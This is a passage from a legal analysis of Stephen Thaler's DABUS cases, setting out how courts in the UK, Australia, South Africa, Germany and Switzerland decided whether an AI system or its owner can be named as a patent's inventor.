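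The Court of Appeal itself gave Thaler permission to appeal, but ruled against him two to one, exactly a year after the High Court had. The Supreme Court heard the case in March 2023, and its five judges unanimously dismissed his appeal on 20 December.

### Why DABUS could not be an inventor

Thaler pointed out that the definition of an inventor, "actual deviser", doesn't include the word "person". His lawyers added that the Act expressly excludes some things from patents, such as computer programs, but doesn't exclude inventions made by machines.

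Lord Kitchin, writing for the UK Supreme Court, said that "deviser" ordinarily means a person who devises something. The rest of the Act fits that meaning, because it lists the inventor first among the people who can have a patent and gives the inventor a right to be named, while a machine can't own a patent or have rights.

The history of the phrase also supports him. Neither side mentioned it, so Lord Justice Birss looked it up himself for the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), and complained of "advocacy being distracted by glamour". Under a 1623 statute, the "true and first inventor" could be someone who had merely brought an invention into the country. Parliament introduced "actual deviser" in 1949 to distinguish the person who came up with the invention from people like importers, and there is no sign that it was thinking about anything other than people.

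Jowitt (2024), in *Tomorrow You Shall Cease to Be a Marionette*, criticises Lord Kitchin's use of precedent. Kitchin relied on a 2007 case in which Lord Hoffmann described the inventor as "the natural person" who came up with the inventive concept. Hoffmann attributed this description to an earlier judge who, according to Jowitt, had never suggested that an inventor must be a person. Jowitt also notes that the Act doesn't specify whether the "person" must be human.

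He has a point, because the argument about rights excludes machines but not companies, which can own patents. The Supreme Court's statement that an inventor must be a natural person rests largely on the older cases. But this doesn't help Thaler, since DABUS is neither a human nor a company.

Jowitt would have liked the court to discuss policy as well, partly to signal to Parliament that the question needs attention. Lord Kitchin declined to consider whether the law ought to protect machine inventions, but he seems to have given a clear enough signal by quoting Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, one of the appeal judges, who had written that if machines' inventions are to get patents, "the 1977 Act will have to be amended".

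Matulionyte (2024), in *AI is not an Inventor*, is more comfortable with the result. She accepts that it might discourage people from developing machines that invent alone, but thinks it will help keep humans actively involved in inventing.

The appeal judges rejected one of the High Court's arguments for requiring a human inventor. Marcus Smith had thought the "inventive step" requirement implied a human mind. Birss pointed out that the test is whether the invention would have been obvious to an imaginary skilled person, so the inventor's thought process is irrelevant. If Parliament allows patents on machine inventions, examiners could therefore keep using the same test.

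### The cow and the calf

Thaler's argument for ownership went like this:

1. Section 7 allows a patent to go to someone who owned the invention from the start under any "rule of law". The rule doesn't have to be in the Patents Act.
2. English law has such a rule in accession, which gives the owner of a cow its calf and the owner of a tree its fruit.
3. The Act already treats an invention as a kind of property before anyone applies for a patent. For example, it provides that some inventions made by employees belong to their employers.
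4. DABUS produced the two inventions, as Thaler had designed it to do, and he was the first person to possess them. They were therefore his.

Abbott took the rule from William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century account of English law gives examples such as the growth of vegetables and the pregnancy of animals. Marcus Smith accepted that the owner of a tree generally owns its fruit, but he found no such rule for patents.

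Lord Kitchin saw two problems. First, Thaler had to claim through an inventor, and there wasn't one. Second, accession applies to physical things that come from other physical things. DABUS had produced ideas for devices and descriptions of how to make them work, and Kitchin found "no principled basis" for applying accession to these. He explained this only briefly and adopted the Court of Appeal's reasons.

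Lord Justice Arnold had given those reasons in more detail. Accession depends on possession. A farmer who keeps a cow can also keep its calf and stop anybody else from having it. But a container design is non-rivalrous, which means that a thousand factories can use it at once without taking it away from Thaler. Owning DABUS therefore doesn't give him control of an idea once other people know it.

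Abbott admitted that he couldn't find a case in which a court had applied accession to something intangible. He also accepted that it sometimes clearly doesn't apply. For example, the owner of a borrowed camera doesn't get the copyright in a photograph someone else takes with it, and the owner of a mobile phone doesn't own all the data it transmits.

### Does it matter that many people can use an idea?

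Arnold's point explains why the rule about calves doesn't automatically extend to ideas, but it doesn't show that a machine's owner couldn't have the right to a patent. Thaler was claiming the right to apply for a patent, which is different from owning the idea. Patents exist largely to give someone exclusive ownership of a right, even though no one can exclusively own the idea itself. The rule about employees also shows that the right can belong from the start to someone other than the inventor.

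The comparison with a calf also fails because two inventors can independently have the same idea, while two cows can't have the same calf. Arnold noted that when that happens, neither inventor can take over the other's application, and the first to file gets the patent. Before anyone files, an inventor has a claim only against people who got the idea from him, a much weaker right than a farmer has in a calf.

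Arnold's better argument was that the second category in section 7 puts somebody else in the inventor's place. An employer, for example, takes the right that the employee would otherwise have had. DABUS could never have had any right, so there was none for Thaler to take. This argument does not depend on whether ideas are like calves, which belong to the cow's owner.

Birss was more open to Thaler's claim, although he didn't decide it. He imagined a burglar breaking into Thaler's office, reading the description of an invention by DABUS and applying for a patent as the inventor. The patent office would grant the application. Birss thought Thaler would have a good claim against the burglar for breach of confidence, so it would be odd if a court couldn't also find that Thaler had the better claim to the patent. He saw no "unsurmountable barrier" to a new rule giving Thaler the right to apply.

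Arnold described a real theft that suggests otherwise. In an Australian case, a man stole four twigs of a valuable kind of nectarine from an orchard and grew his own trees from them. The grower won an order for the wood because the thief had taken confidential genetic information, not because the grower owned that information. A court could likewise punish Thaler's burglar without treating the invention as Thaler's property. There would still be nobody with a proper claim to the patent, which is the result Birss found odd.

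Thaler also cited the British copyright rule for works with no human author. Marcus Smith replied that copyright arises automatically, whereas somebody has to apply for a patent. A simpler answer is that Parliament never wrote an equivalent rule for patents.

Some academics think legislators should favour the AI's owner. Saw and Chan (2023), in *Of Inventorship and Patent Ownership*, propose a statute that would eventually recognise fully autonomous machines as inventors and give the patents to their owners by default. Matulionyte and Lee (2022) also favour the owner, arguing that this is more certain and involves lower transaction costs than the alternatives. If a user wants to exploit the output commercially, the user and owner can agree on a different arrangement by contract.

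### The dissent

On the last question, Birss thought the office couldn't treat the applications as withdrawn, because section 13 only requires applicants to state what they believe.

He relied on the law before 1977. Under that law, an applicant who wasn't the inventor needed the inventor's written assent, and companies complained that they couldn't always tell whose assent they needed. Even an honest mistake could put a patent at risk. In 1970 a government committee recommended that applicants should simply name whoever they believed to be the inventor, and recognised that the office couldn't check.

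Birss read the 1977 Act as adopting this approach. The office collects the information and makes it public, but granting a patent doesn't mean it endorses what the applicant wrote. Anyone who thinks they have a better right can bring their own claim. Birss cited a 1987 case in which the judge said the office didn't have to be satisfied that an applicant's claim was good.

Thaler honestly believed that no person had devised the inventions, and nobody suspected him of hiding one. Birss therefore thought Thaler had met the first requirement of section 13, even though his statement identified no person. He reasoned that all inventors are people, but it doesn't follow that every invention has an inventor. In his view, the office could leave the inventor's name off the patent.

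Birss thought Thaler had also met the second requirement, because he had explained that he claimed the right as the owner of DABUS. If that claim was correct, it would entitle him to the patents. Birss acknowledged that nobody might ever test it, since only a person claiming the patents for himself could challenge Thaler. He thought Parliament had accepted this possibility when it simplified the system.

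Birss also pointed out that the office would have believed Thaler if he had falsely named himself as the inventor. The office's own lawyer told the court that such a patent would probably have survived, because it was hard to see who would be entitled to challenge it. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported Birss's reasoning when the case reached the UK Supreme Court.

### Why the other judges disagreed

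Elisabeth Laing thought that failing to identify the inventor was very different from declaring that the inventor wasn't a person. She also found a contradiction in the dissent, where Birss wrote that Thaler had identified "the person or persons" he believed to be the inventors, and then, in the next sentence, that Thaler's statement identified no person.

Arnold considered the sincerity of Thaler's belief "neither here nor there" because Thaler's answer was legally impossible. The office didn't need to investigate any facts, because the application had to fail even if everything on the form was true.

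The UK Supreme Court agreed with the majority. Lord Kitchin accepted that section 13 requires little of applicants, so that nobody loses a patent over an honest mistake. But Thaler hadn't made a mistake about how the inventions came about. The office had accepted that he owned DABUS, so the only remaining question was whether owning it legally entitled him to the patents, and the court held that it didn't.

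All the judges agreed that the office could reject some explanations without investigating. For example, if C applies and states only that A transferred the rights to B, C hasn't explained his own right to the patent. Birss thought the office should ask only whether the applicant's claim would entitle him to the patent if it were correct. The majority let it also ask whether the claim could be correct under existing law. The majority's reading seems better, because section 7 allows patents to be granted to the people it lists and "to no other person". It would be strange if the office had to grant a patent to someone whose own form showed that he wasn't entitled to it.

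But Birss was right that this check mostly catches honest applicants, since someone who conceals the machine's role and names himself as the inventor is likely to pass. Matulionyte writes that the gaps the case exposed include how inventorship claims are checked and who owns inventions made with AI's help.

### If Thaler had called DABUS a tool

Lord Kitchin emphasised that Thaler had never argued in this case that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool". If he had, the outcome "might well have been different". Marcus Smith had similarly written in 2020 that it wouldn't be improper to argue that the owner of such a machine was the actual deviser. Neither judge decided whether the argument would succeed.

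Saw and Chan think that DABUS is best seen as a tool. They compare Thaler to someone who builds a computer model to solve a problem with too many variables to work out by hand. That person gets the credit for the solution, even if he doesn't understand all the mathematics and would never have found the answer himself. Thaler designed the system, chose its training data and defined which outcomes it should treat as desirable. The machine could also produce useless outputs, so he had to recognise the useful ones.

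The comparison is weaker if Thaler is right that he never gave DABUS a problem to solve, because someone who builds a model to improve an engine part at least knows what he wants to improve.

Kitchin's remark also came late for Thaler, who had been telling the patent office for five years that he wasn't the inventor. After the judgment, he named himself as the inventor on a divisional application, one split off from an earlier filing. According to IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), the examiner objected again, and Thaler lost the court case that followed.

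## Why did South Africa grant the patent and an Australian judge accept DABUS?

South Africa granted Thaler a patent because its patent office checks the forms and doesn't examine the invention. Two days later, on 30 July 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted DABUS as an inventor. He held that the word "inventor" can cover a machine, that nothing in the Patents Act rules this out, and that recognising machine inventors serves the Act's purpose. Five appeal judges unanimously reversed his decision in April 2022.

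### The South African patent

South Africa's patent office, the Companies and Intellectual Property Commission, published patent 2021/03242 on 28 July 2021. It names DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. Managing IP's *DABUS* quotes Abbott calling the grant "a key step" towards encouraging people to develop and use inventive AI.

The common view is that South Africa's grant means little. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) explains that the patent office mainly checked that the forms were complete and correct, so it never decided whether an AI can be an inventor. The Conversation reports that many critics attributed the grant to an oversight by an unreliable office, though the article's author disagreed.

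At the hearing transcribed in the High Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2022), Thaler's barrister David Shavin argued that naming the inventor is a matter of form. The IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021) also describes it as a formality, which an applicant must satisfy before an office considers granting a patent.

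The British and American patent offices also rejected DABUS while checking formalities, so the lack of a fuller examination in South Africa doesn't explain the different result. South African officials accepted much the same entry on the form. But they gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether they considered if an AI could be an inventor or only checked that the inventor's name was filled in.

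The forms may also have been defective. South African law requires an applicant who isn't the inventor to prove that he acquired the right to apply. Christopher Mhangwane and David Cochrane, who checked the filings for the law firm Spoor & Fisher, found no such proof. On one form, the applicant's side had struck out the printed words about acquiring the right by assignment from the inventor. A declaration in the PCT application identified DABUS as the inventor but didn't explain how Thaler had acquired the right.

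South Africa's patent office may have relied on a 2009 directive that waives proof of assignment when the same applicant filed both the PCT application and the earlier application it is based on. Mhangwane and Cochrane think the directive only excuses applicants from proving that the application hasn't changed hands. If they are right, Thaler's application should have failed even a check of the forms.

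Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), in *AI inventorship*, argue that the office made the right decision, "whether intentional or not". The South African Act calls the inventor "him", but courts there interpret statutes according to their purpose, and government policy treats patents as a way to promote innovation. Thaldar and Naidoo add that an applicant must still name an inventor who has died, even though the dead can't hold rights. The example doesn't help DABUS much, because a dead inventor once had rights that could pass to the estate, and DABUS never had any. They also rely on Beach's judgment, which was still good law when they wrote.

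Anyone can challenge the patent in the South African courts, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor*. The Spoor & Fisher review, written in late 2022, mentions no challenge. A competitor would have little reason to pay for one unless it wanted to sell something the patent covers.

### How the Australian case began

Thaler's application entered the Australian system in September 2020. A regulation requires anyone applying through the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) to provide "the name of the inventor". The patent office asked Thaler for a human name, but he defended naming DABUS, so in February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents ruled that the application had lapsed.

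The Patents Act 1990 doesn't define "inventor", but section 15 limits who can receive a patent. It must be a person who:

- is the inventor;
- would have a right to the assignment of the patent once it existed, as an employer might;
- derives title to the invention from the inventor, or from somebody with such a right to an assignment;
- legally represents a person who qualified in one of these ways but has died.

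The Deputy Commissioner accepted that people might now reasonably describe some machines as inventors, but he didn't think section 15 could work if the inventor was a machine. His reason was that a machine can't assign a patent, and its owner can't derive title from it. Even if Thaler owned the machine's output the way the owner of a tree owns its fruit, he would own it automatically, without any title passing from the machine to him.

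Thaler asked the Federal Court to review this decision.

### Beach's four steps

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Beach started with the word "inventor". It is an agent noun, a noun made from a verb to name whatever performs the action, like "computer", "dishwasher" and "lawnmower", which can each name a person or a thing. "Computer" originally meant a person who did calculations, and people began using it for machines once machines could calculate. Beach wasn't troubled that some dictionaries define an inventor as "someone" who invents, because dictionaries record past usage.

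Beach also asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?" He thought the idea of an inventor should widen as science advances, as the High Court had said the idea of a patentable invention must.

The comparison with computers shows that "inventor" *could* refer to a machine, but not that it does in this Act. A "voter" is whoever votes, yet nobody would read an election law as letting machines vote. Sophie Goddard, the patent office's barrister, later made the same point more generally when she told the High Court that what an agent noun can refer to depends on the particular word.

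Second, Beach found that the Act contains no rule against machine inventors. He treated section 15 as a rule about who can own a patent. DABUS isn't a person, so it could never receive one, but he called it a fallacy to conclude from this that it can't be the inventor. Beach also found that the test for an inventive step doesn't require a human mind, and Lord Justice Birss found the same in England two months later.

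Some other provisions were plainly written for human inventors. One prohibits patent office staff from buying or selling patents but exempts the inventor. Beach answered that the exemption has no effect when the inventor is a machine. He had more trouble with a provision about an "inventor's successor in title", which suggests that the inventor had title to pass on. He read it as including successors to an inventor who never held title, which is a strained use of "successor".

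Beach's third step was to consider the Act's purpose. A recently added clause states that the patent system should promote "economic wellbeing through technological innovation" and the spread of technology. He agreed with Abbott about incentives and secrecy, borrowed the phone battery example, and described at length how researchers use AI to find drugs.

The patent office replied that the same clause requires balancing the interests of "producers, owners and users of technology and the public". Beach gave this side of the balance little attention. He dismissed the fear of too many applications because a person must make each one, but that wouldn't limit how many a person makes.

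Finally, Beach considered how Thaler could own the patent. He held that a person can derive title from an inventor who never owned anything, since "derives" ordinarily means "obtains" or "acquires". Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code, controlled DABUS, and possessed its output as soon as it appeared. Beach also accepted the analogy to the ownership of crops and young animals, which the British courts had rejected.

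The judge thought Thaler might also qualify through a right to an assignment. If someone stole the invention and patented it, Thaler could demand the patent from the thief, and the inventor would play no part in the transfer.

Beach held only that Thaler might be entitled to a patent. That was enough because the office wouldn't have to decide the question for some years. Beach set aside the refusal and sent the application back to the office.

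### The Full Court's answer

The Full Court, the Federal Court's appeal bench, overturned his decision on 13 April 2022 in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*. The five judges first noted that in 2015 the government had added the regulation's requirement to name an inventor so that the applicant's right to a patent would be clear. They concluded that "inventor" must mean the same in the regulation as in section 15, where that right comes from.

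Beach had treated the categories in section 15 as alternatives, but the Full Court read them as a chain that starts with a human inventor. Someone claiming a right to an assignment needs the inventor to have made the first assignment, which a machine can't do. Someone who derives title must derive it from "the inventor", which most naturally means the same human inventor who could have received the patent personally. Beach's example of a thief doesn't change this, because on the Full Court's reading the victim must still trace a claim back to a human inventor.

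The Act's history supports this reading. Australia's patent laws of 1903 and 1952 allowed applications by the "actual inventor" and by people claiming through that inventor. They referred to inventors who had died or lived abroad, which makes sense only for people. Nothing in the documents prepared for the 1990 Act suggested that Parliament meant to change the inventor's role, and according to the official explanation of section 15, a patent could go only to the inventor or "a person deriving rights from the inventor".

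The judges acknowledged that no earlier case had involved a machine, so references to "persons" in those cases weren't conclusive. They relied instead on the assumption behind the cases, that an invention comes from a human mind and the patent rewards that person's ingenuity. They also quoted a 2015 High Court decision on gene patents, which described an invention as "something brought about by human action". The quotation is weaker support, because the High Court was distinguishing inventions from information found in nature and had no reason to think about machines.

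The Full Court warned judges against choosing a desirable policy, attributing it to Parliament, and then calling it the purpose of the law. It thought Beach had apparently done this. It listed policy questions such as whether to redefine "inventor", who should own what an AI invents, and whether the standard for an inventive step should change. It said these deserved attention "with some urgency" but did not try to answer them.

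The patent office had also complained that Beach relied on facts outside the evidence. These included most of his explanation of neural networks, his survey of drug research, and a passage in which Thaler called DABUS "a paradigm shift in machine learning". The Full Court noted the problem but did not need to rule on it.

### How much of Beach's reasoning survives

The reversal fully refutes Beach's claim that the Act allows machine inventors. He relied on the lack of an express exclusion, but section 15 can exclude machines without mentioning them if every right to a patent must start with a person. His argument from the Act's purpose also fails, because a general aim of promoting innovation can't replace the chain of title that Parliament set out.

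The judge's point about language partly survives. The Full Court described his list of agent nouns but never showed that "inventor" can't name a thing in ordinary English. It cited cases that define an inventor as the person who makes or devises the invention, then relied mainly on the structure of section 15. A future Parliament could use "inventor" for a machine without misusing the word.

The Full Court left intact Beach's view that the test for an inventive step doesn't depend on how the inventor thought. It also didn't decide whether his economic argument was right, since a court can reject a policy as a guide to interpreting the Act without deciding whether the policy is good.

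Whether Thaler owns what DABUS produces is also undecided. The judges said the question did not arise, because any rights he had in the output couldn't make up for the lack of a human inventor. They rejected Beach's reasoning that those rights could entitle Thaler to a patent.

### Was Thaler the inventor after all?

Beach had worried that if DABUS couldn't be the inventor, nobody could patent what an AI devised. The Full Court didn't accept this, because a human might legally be the inventor even when an AI produced the invention.

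For this case, the two sides had agreed that DABUS had produced the alleged invention and that Thaler was not the inventor. But the Full Court pointed out that whether someone counts as an inventor is a question of law, and said that whether this application had a human inventor "remains undecided". A court deciding that question might have to consider that Thaler owned the source code and the computer and paid to run them.

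Beach considered DABUS only "semi-autonomous". He recorded that, during its training, it generated ideas for people to approve or reject before Thaler let it run freely.

Thaler then needed special leave, or permission, to appeal to the High Court, Australia's highest court. Three of its judges heard his request on 11 November 2022 and spent much of the hearing on the agreed facts. Justice Edelman said that without argument on whether a natural person could be the inventor, "we are groping in the dark". Justice Gleeson asked whether the patent office would argue that Thaler was the inventor. Goddard said it couldn't, because of the facts it had agreed to.

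Edelman suggested that Thaler could have named himself and let the office object. Shavin replied that Thaler would then have been putting something he believed untrue on the form. Edelman answered that this was treating inventorship as purely a question of fact. Thaler might honestly describe what DABUS did and still be wrong about who the law regards as the inventor.

The office's position also had a problem. Edelman saw "a significant hole" in section 15 if an invention could exist without an inventor, and Goddard, when pressed, accepted that her argument allowed for such an invention. Shavin had already agreed that section 15 assumes every invention has an inventor.

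Edelman was also sceptical about ownership. When Shavin said that a cattle breeder derives title to the calves, Edelman replied that the breeder gets *original* title, which doesn't come from anyone else, whereas the Act requires title derived from the inventor. The Deputy Commissioner had made the same point with the fruit tree, and it seems the best answer to Beach's reading of "derives". However, Edelman's comment was a remark in a hearing, not a ruling.

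The judges adjourned for four minutes and then refused Thaler leave to appeal, with costs, because the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions he wanted to raise. They left the Full Court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

Mark Summerfield thought the High Court was right. In Patentology's *DABUS Down* (2022), he explained that Australian evidence law prevents parties from contradicting facts they have agreed for a case. The Full Court therefore had to decide the appeal on the agreed facts, but the High Court was free to refuse a hypothetical question. Under Edelman's alternative, Summerfield expected that Thaler would have had to name himself first and then admit during examination that he credited DABUS. The office could then have asked how he was entitled to a patent, and he might have had to produce evidence of how the inventions came about.

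## Why did German and Swiss courts accept Thaler himself as the inventor?

German and Swiss courts agreed with the British and American judges that a machine can't be an inventor. But they held that a person can still be the inventor when an AI system did most of the work, so Thaler could put his own name on the form.

Neither ruling gave Thaler a patent. The German court decided only that he had filled in the form acceptably, and didn't consider whether what he wrote was true. The Swiss court went further and found that he had done enough to be the inventor.

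### Four ways to fill in the form

Thaler filed a German application for the container on 17 October 2019 and one for the light twelve days later. Both named DABUS as the inventor and stated that an artificial intelligence had created the invention independently. The German patent office rejected both on 24 March 2020 because DABUS wasn't a human being.

Under section 37 of the German Patent Act, an applicant has fifteen months to name the inventor and must affirm that, to his knowledge, nobody else was involved. Another section requires him to tell the truth. Thaler said that, as in the United States, he had to choose between making a false statement and having his application rejected, because he had had no influence on the problem or its solution.

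He appealed to the Federal Patent Court, in German the Bundespatentgericht. In the container case he offered it four designations, in order of preference:

1. DABUS as the inventor, care of Thaler.
2. No inventor, because no human qualified.
3. Thaler as the inventor, with a note in the description of the invention that an AI called DABUS had created it.
4. Thaler as the inventor, with an addition on the form itself that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

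On 11 November, the 11th Senate of the Bundespatentgericht accepted the "caused" wording in *FOOD CONTAINER* (2021) and rejected the rest. The full opinion appeared the following April. IPWatchdog's *German Decision Could Provide an Answer to AI Inventorship* (2022) suggested that the decision might resolve the whole problem, because an applicant could name a human and still acknowledge what the AI had done.

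The 11th Senate thought Thaler's dilemma didn't exist. The duty to tell the truth covers facts, and his belief that DABUS was the inventor was a legal opinion. He could therefore describe honestly what the machine did and still name himself. (Justice Edelman made much the same suggestion in Australia a year later.)

This is a good answer to the claim that DABUS was "the inventor", because that claim depends on what the law means by the word. It is a weaker answer to Thaler's claim that he had no influence on the problem or its solution, because that is mostly a claim about what happened.

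The judges also explained why only a human can be an inventor. German law requires the inventor to be named to recognise that person's achievement. German lawyers call this *Erfinderehre*, the inventor's honour, and a machine has no such honour to protect. An applicant also loses nothing financially by leaving the machine out, because an invention can be patentable regardless of how somebody arrived at it.

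The president of the patent office, who had joined the case, objected that the "caused" wording isn't among the items the regulations list for the form. The judges replied that the list isn't exhaustive. The official form already had boxes for unlisted items, such as the applicant's reference number, and the office didn't have to publish everything Thaler wrote.

Kim (2022), in *The Paradox of the DABUS Judgment of the German Federal Patent Court*, pointed out how strange it was that the court let Thaler designate himself as the container's inventor when he had insisted that he hadn't invented it.

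### A second panel disagrees

The application for the light went to a different panel of the same court, the 18th Senate. Thaler offered it eight versions, including the "caused" wording that the 11th Senate had accepted. The judges rejected all eight on 21 June in the Bundespatentgericht's *18 W (pat) 28/20* (2023). They thought that saying he had caused DABUS to generate the invention contradicted naming him as the inventor. JUVE Patent's *Germany's latest Dabus decision aligns with European approach* noted that the two panels now disagreed.

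But the two panels disagreed only about what Thaler could write after his name. The 18th Senate had no objection to Thaler himself. It said that if he was the only person who had used the machine, he could call himself the inventor and the office wouldn't check.

The 18th Senate also had a better argument against naming DABUS, based on the history of German patent law. Before 1936, German practice recognised "company inventions", which grew out of a firm's experience and equipment and which nobody could trace to particular employees. The Patent Act of 1936 ended this practice to protect individual inventors. The judges saw no difference in principle between crediting a whole firm and crediting one machine in it.

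That partly answers Thaler's complaint that lawmakers had never foreseen AI inventors. They had already dealt with inventions that seemed to have no human inventor, and had required a person's name anyway.

### The Federal Court of Justice

Thaler and the president of the patent office both appealed against the container ruling. On 11 June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed both appeals without a hearing (case X ZB 5/22). The court thus accepted the "caused" wording but not the other three designations.

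The court reasoned as follows:

- **The inventor must be human.** Being an inventor is partly a matter of fact, since somebody has to find the technical solution. But it also brings legal rights, including the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, and a machine can't hold rights.
- **The human's part can be modest.** In earlier cases about joint inventors, the court had held that a contribution doesn't have to be inventive by itself. It excludes only contributions that made no difference to the overall result and those that a person made on somebody else's instructions. With AI, it is therefore enough that a human contribution "significantly influenced the overall success".
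- **There will be somebody to name.** The judges wrote that, as far as science currently knows, no system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. An applicant can therefore reasonably be expected to name at least one person, even if he thinks the AI made the main contribution.
- **The office doesn't check the answer.** The applicant has to judge who the inventor is from what he knows. Anyone who claims to be the true inventor can demand the right to the patent in separate proceedings.
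- **The addition makes no legal difference.** It presents DABUS as the means Thaler used, not as a second inventor, and the office can ignore it when it enters his name in its records.

The court rejected the note in the description because a reader couldn't tell whether Thaler was mentioning a tool he had used or denying that he was the inventor. Thaler also hadn't asked the office to examine the invention, and until an applicant does, he can change the description only for a few reasons, such as correcting an obvious mistake.

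The two wordings differ only slightly, since in both, DABUS produced the container. But in one of them, Thaler acts and uses DABUS as a tool. The verb in the German decision, *veranlasst*, means "caused" or "prompted", which makes him the person who started the process. This distinction is workable for an office that looks only at the paperwork, but it isn't obvious, and the European Patent Office's appeal board later refused the same German words on its own form.

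### How much does a person have to do?

The Federal Court of Justice deliberately left this open. It mentioned several things that might make someone the inventor:

- making, owning or possessing the AI system;
- programming it or training it in some special way;
- starting the search that led to the invention;
- checking the results and choosing among them.

German legal writers disagree about which of these contributions are enough. The judges said the kind and intensity of the contribution weren't decisive in this case, because under any of these views an applicant could find a human contribution and decide who the inventor was. They still required the contribution to have influenced the result significantly.

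The weakest step in the reasoning is from "a human was involved" to "a human is the inventor". Every AI system has makers, but some of those makers are as remote from the invention as the parents and teachers in Abbott's comparison. The word "significantly" presumably excludes such people, but the court didn't explain how.

In Abbott's phone battery example, the user started the search and the programmers built the system. Under the German standard, the user, the programmers, or both might be the inventors. An American court would ask who conceived the complete invention, and might find that no human did.

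The German court let Thaler write that he had caused the invention, but it didn't hold that causing an invention is always enough to count as its inventor. The Artificial Inventor Project goes further than the decision when it writes that, under the German rule, a human inventor "need only cause an invention to be made", though this is a natural reading.

The court also did not hold that AI-generated inventions were patentable, although the project says it did. The judges left open whether using AI might count against an invention when an examiner asks if it was obvious. They added that naming an inventor doesn't presuppose that the invention deserves a patent.

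### The Swiss judgment

Thaler's Swiss application dates from 13 April 2021 and covers both inventions. After the Swiss patent office refused it in March 2024, he appealed to the Federal Administrative Court. He asked the court to accept DABUS as the inventor or, failing that, no inventor, and as a last resort himself.

The judges held a public hearing in October 2024. They then asked Thaler for evidence of how DABUS had come to make the invention, which the German courts had not done. He sent them a signed declaration.

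The Bundesverwaltungsgericht rejected DABUS as the inventor in *B-2532/2024* (26 June 2025) because Swiss law treats the inventor as a person, with a first name, a surname and a place of residence. The court acknowledged that lawmakers hadn't had AI in mind and thought it reasonable to interpret the Patents Act in light of newer technology. But it said that people still take part when AI is used, and that they may deserve the credit or even the patent. It also rejected naming nobody, because the Act plainly requires the applicant to name the inventor.

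That left Thaler, who argued that he should count as the inventor because he owned DABUS. The court wasn't convinced, since paying for the means of making an invention doesn't make someone an inventor. It looked instead at what he had done.

Nobody disputed that Thaler had helped supply the data and train the system, or that he had sent the invention to his patent attorneys. In his declaration, he wrote that DABUS had converted its chains of ideas into natural language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The court concluded that he had received finished solutions from the machine and had himself recognised them as an invention the law could protect. Together, these facts were enough to make him the inventor.

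So Thaler won on the basis of a contribution that he had spent years denying.

The judges found support in what they called the predominant view among legal writers, that the inventor is whoever recognises the AI's output as a patentable invention. On this view it doesn't matter how the output arose, just as people can patent things they discover by accident. Other writers favour the person who assembled the data or the person who set the problem.

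The court found the predominant view understandable but didn't adopt it as a general rule. It held only that a person who contributes in several relevant ways will probably qualify as an inventor. Someone who only read the output, like the intern in Abbott's example, might not.

The patent office argued that DABUS couldn't technically have made the invention without further human help, yet still opposed naming Thaler as the inventor. It didn't explain what help was needed. The court also doubted that DABUS had worked without a user's input, but decided it didn't need to settle the question.

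Early in the judgment, the judges agreed with the office that Thaler had missed the deadline for changing the inventor's name, which was sixteen months after his first filing in October 2018. They later ordered the office to accept the change, but did not explain how that order was consistent with the missed deadline.

### If DABUS recognised the inventions itself

In December 2023 Thaler told the European Patent Office that "the machine rather than a person identified the novelty and salience" of the container. He repeated that DABUS had received only general training and no particular problem to solve. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026) quotes this statement and describes identifying an invention's novelty and salience as "the core work of an inventor".

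The German decision doesn't depend on whether this is true, because the office has to accept a clear designation without checking it. If somebody did check, Thaler's statement would rule out most of the contributions on the German list, since it would mean that he did no special training and that DABUS did the selecting. He would still have built, owned and run the machine, but the Federal Court of Justice didn't decide whether that is enough. It may never have to, because only someone claiming to be the true inventor could bring the challenge it described, and no such person has appeared.

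The Swiss judgment is more open to challenge because it relies partly on Thaler having recognised the invention, and he says the machine did. In the sentence the court quotes from his declaration, he says only that he passed some text to his attorneys.

Still, the court's inference seems fair, because even if DABUS picked out the idea first, Thaler presumably decided for himself that it was worth a patent application.

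The inference would fail if Thaler had just forwarded whatever DABUS ranked highest. His attorneys may then have been the first people to recognize an invention in the output, which on the predominant view would make one of them the inventor. Thaler would have contributed only the data and the training, which by his own account were general.

### What Thaler actually won

The Artificial Inventor Project's status page, *Patent*, last updated on 6 March 2026, lists Germany, Switzerland and South Africa among the places that have granted the applications. This is misleading, because by the project's own account neither the German nor the Swiss court granted a patent.

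In Germany, the container application went back to the patent office for further examination. Thaler does have a German utility model from 2022, which is a cheaper and weaker form of protection than a patent. The German office registers utility models without examining whether the invention is new or inventive, so his doesn't show that any official thought the container deserved protection. It also isn't a result of the Federal Court of Justice case, because he got it two years before the court ruled.

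Thaler may also have run out of time to get a German patent. An applicant has seven years from filing to request examination, according to the FIM-Portal, an official German directory of public services. That period ended in October 2026 for the container application. The Federal Court of Justice noted in June 2024 that Thaler hadn't requested examination, and the project's page doesn't mention a request. Unless he made one after the ruling, his right to name himself on the application has no practical use.

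The light's status is more doubtful. The 18th Senate allowed Thaler to appeal, and he would have had a good chance with the "caused" wording, because the Federal Court of Justice later accepted it for the container. But the project reports no result for the light, whose seven years also ended in October 2026.

The Swiss court overturned the refusal and ordered the patent office to continue its examination with Thaler as the inventor. According to the project, the office didn't appeal, so the ruling stands. In a passage about costs, the judges wrote loosely that the patent would be registered, which may be why some people think Thaler got one. The project gives no number or date for a Swiss patent.

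The court treated Thaler as having won one-sixth of his case, because he would get the application only with his third choice of details. He had to pay 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in court costs.

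## Why did the European Patent Office and the UK refuse Thaler as the named inventor?

The European Patent Office (EPO) and the English High Court each refused Thaler as the named inventor because they found that his papers contradicted each other. He named himself as the inventor on the form but stated in attached papers that DABUS had conceived the invention. Neither held that a person can't be the inventor of something an AI system produced.

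Both offices would almost certainly have accepted the same form with nothing attached, because neither checks whether the named person is really the inventor. Thaler filed a plain form at the EPO in January 2026, less than four weeks before the final hearing, and the appeal board wouldn't consider it.

### The EPO's rulings of 2021

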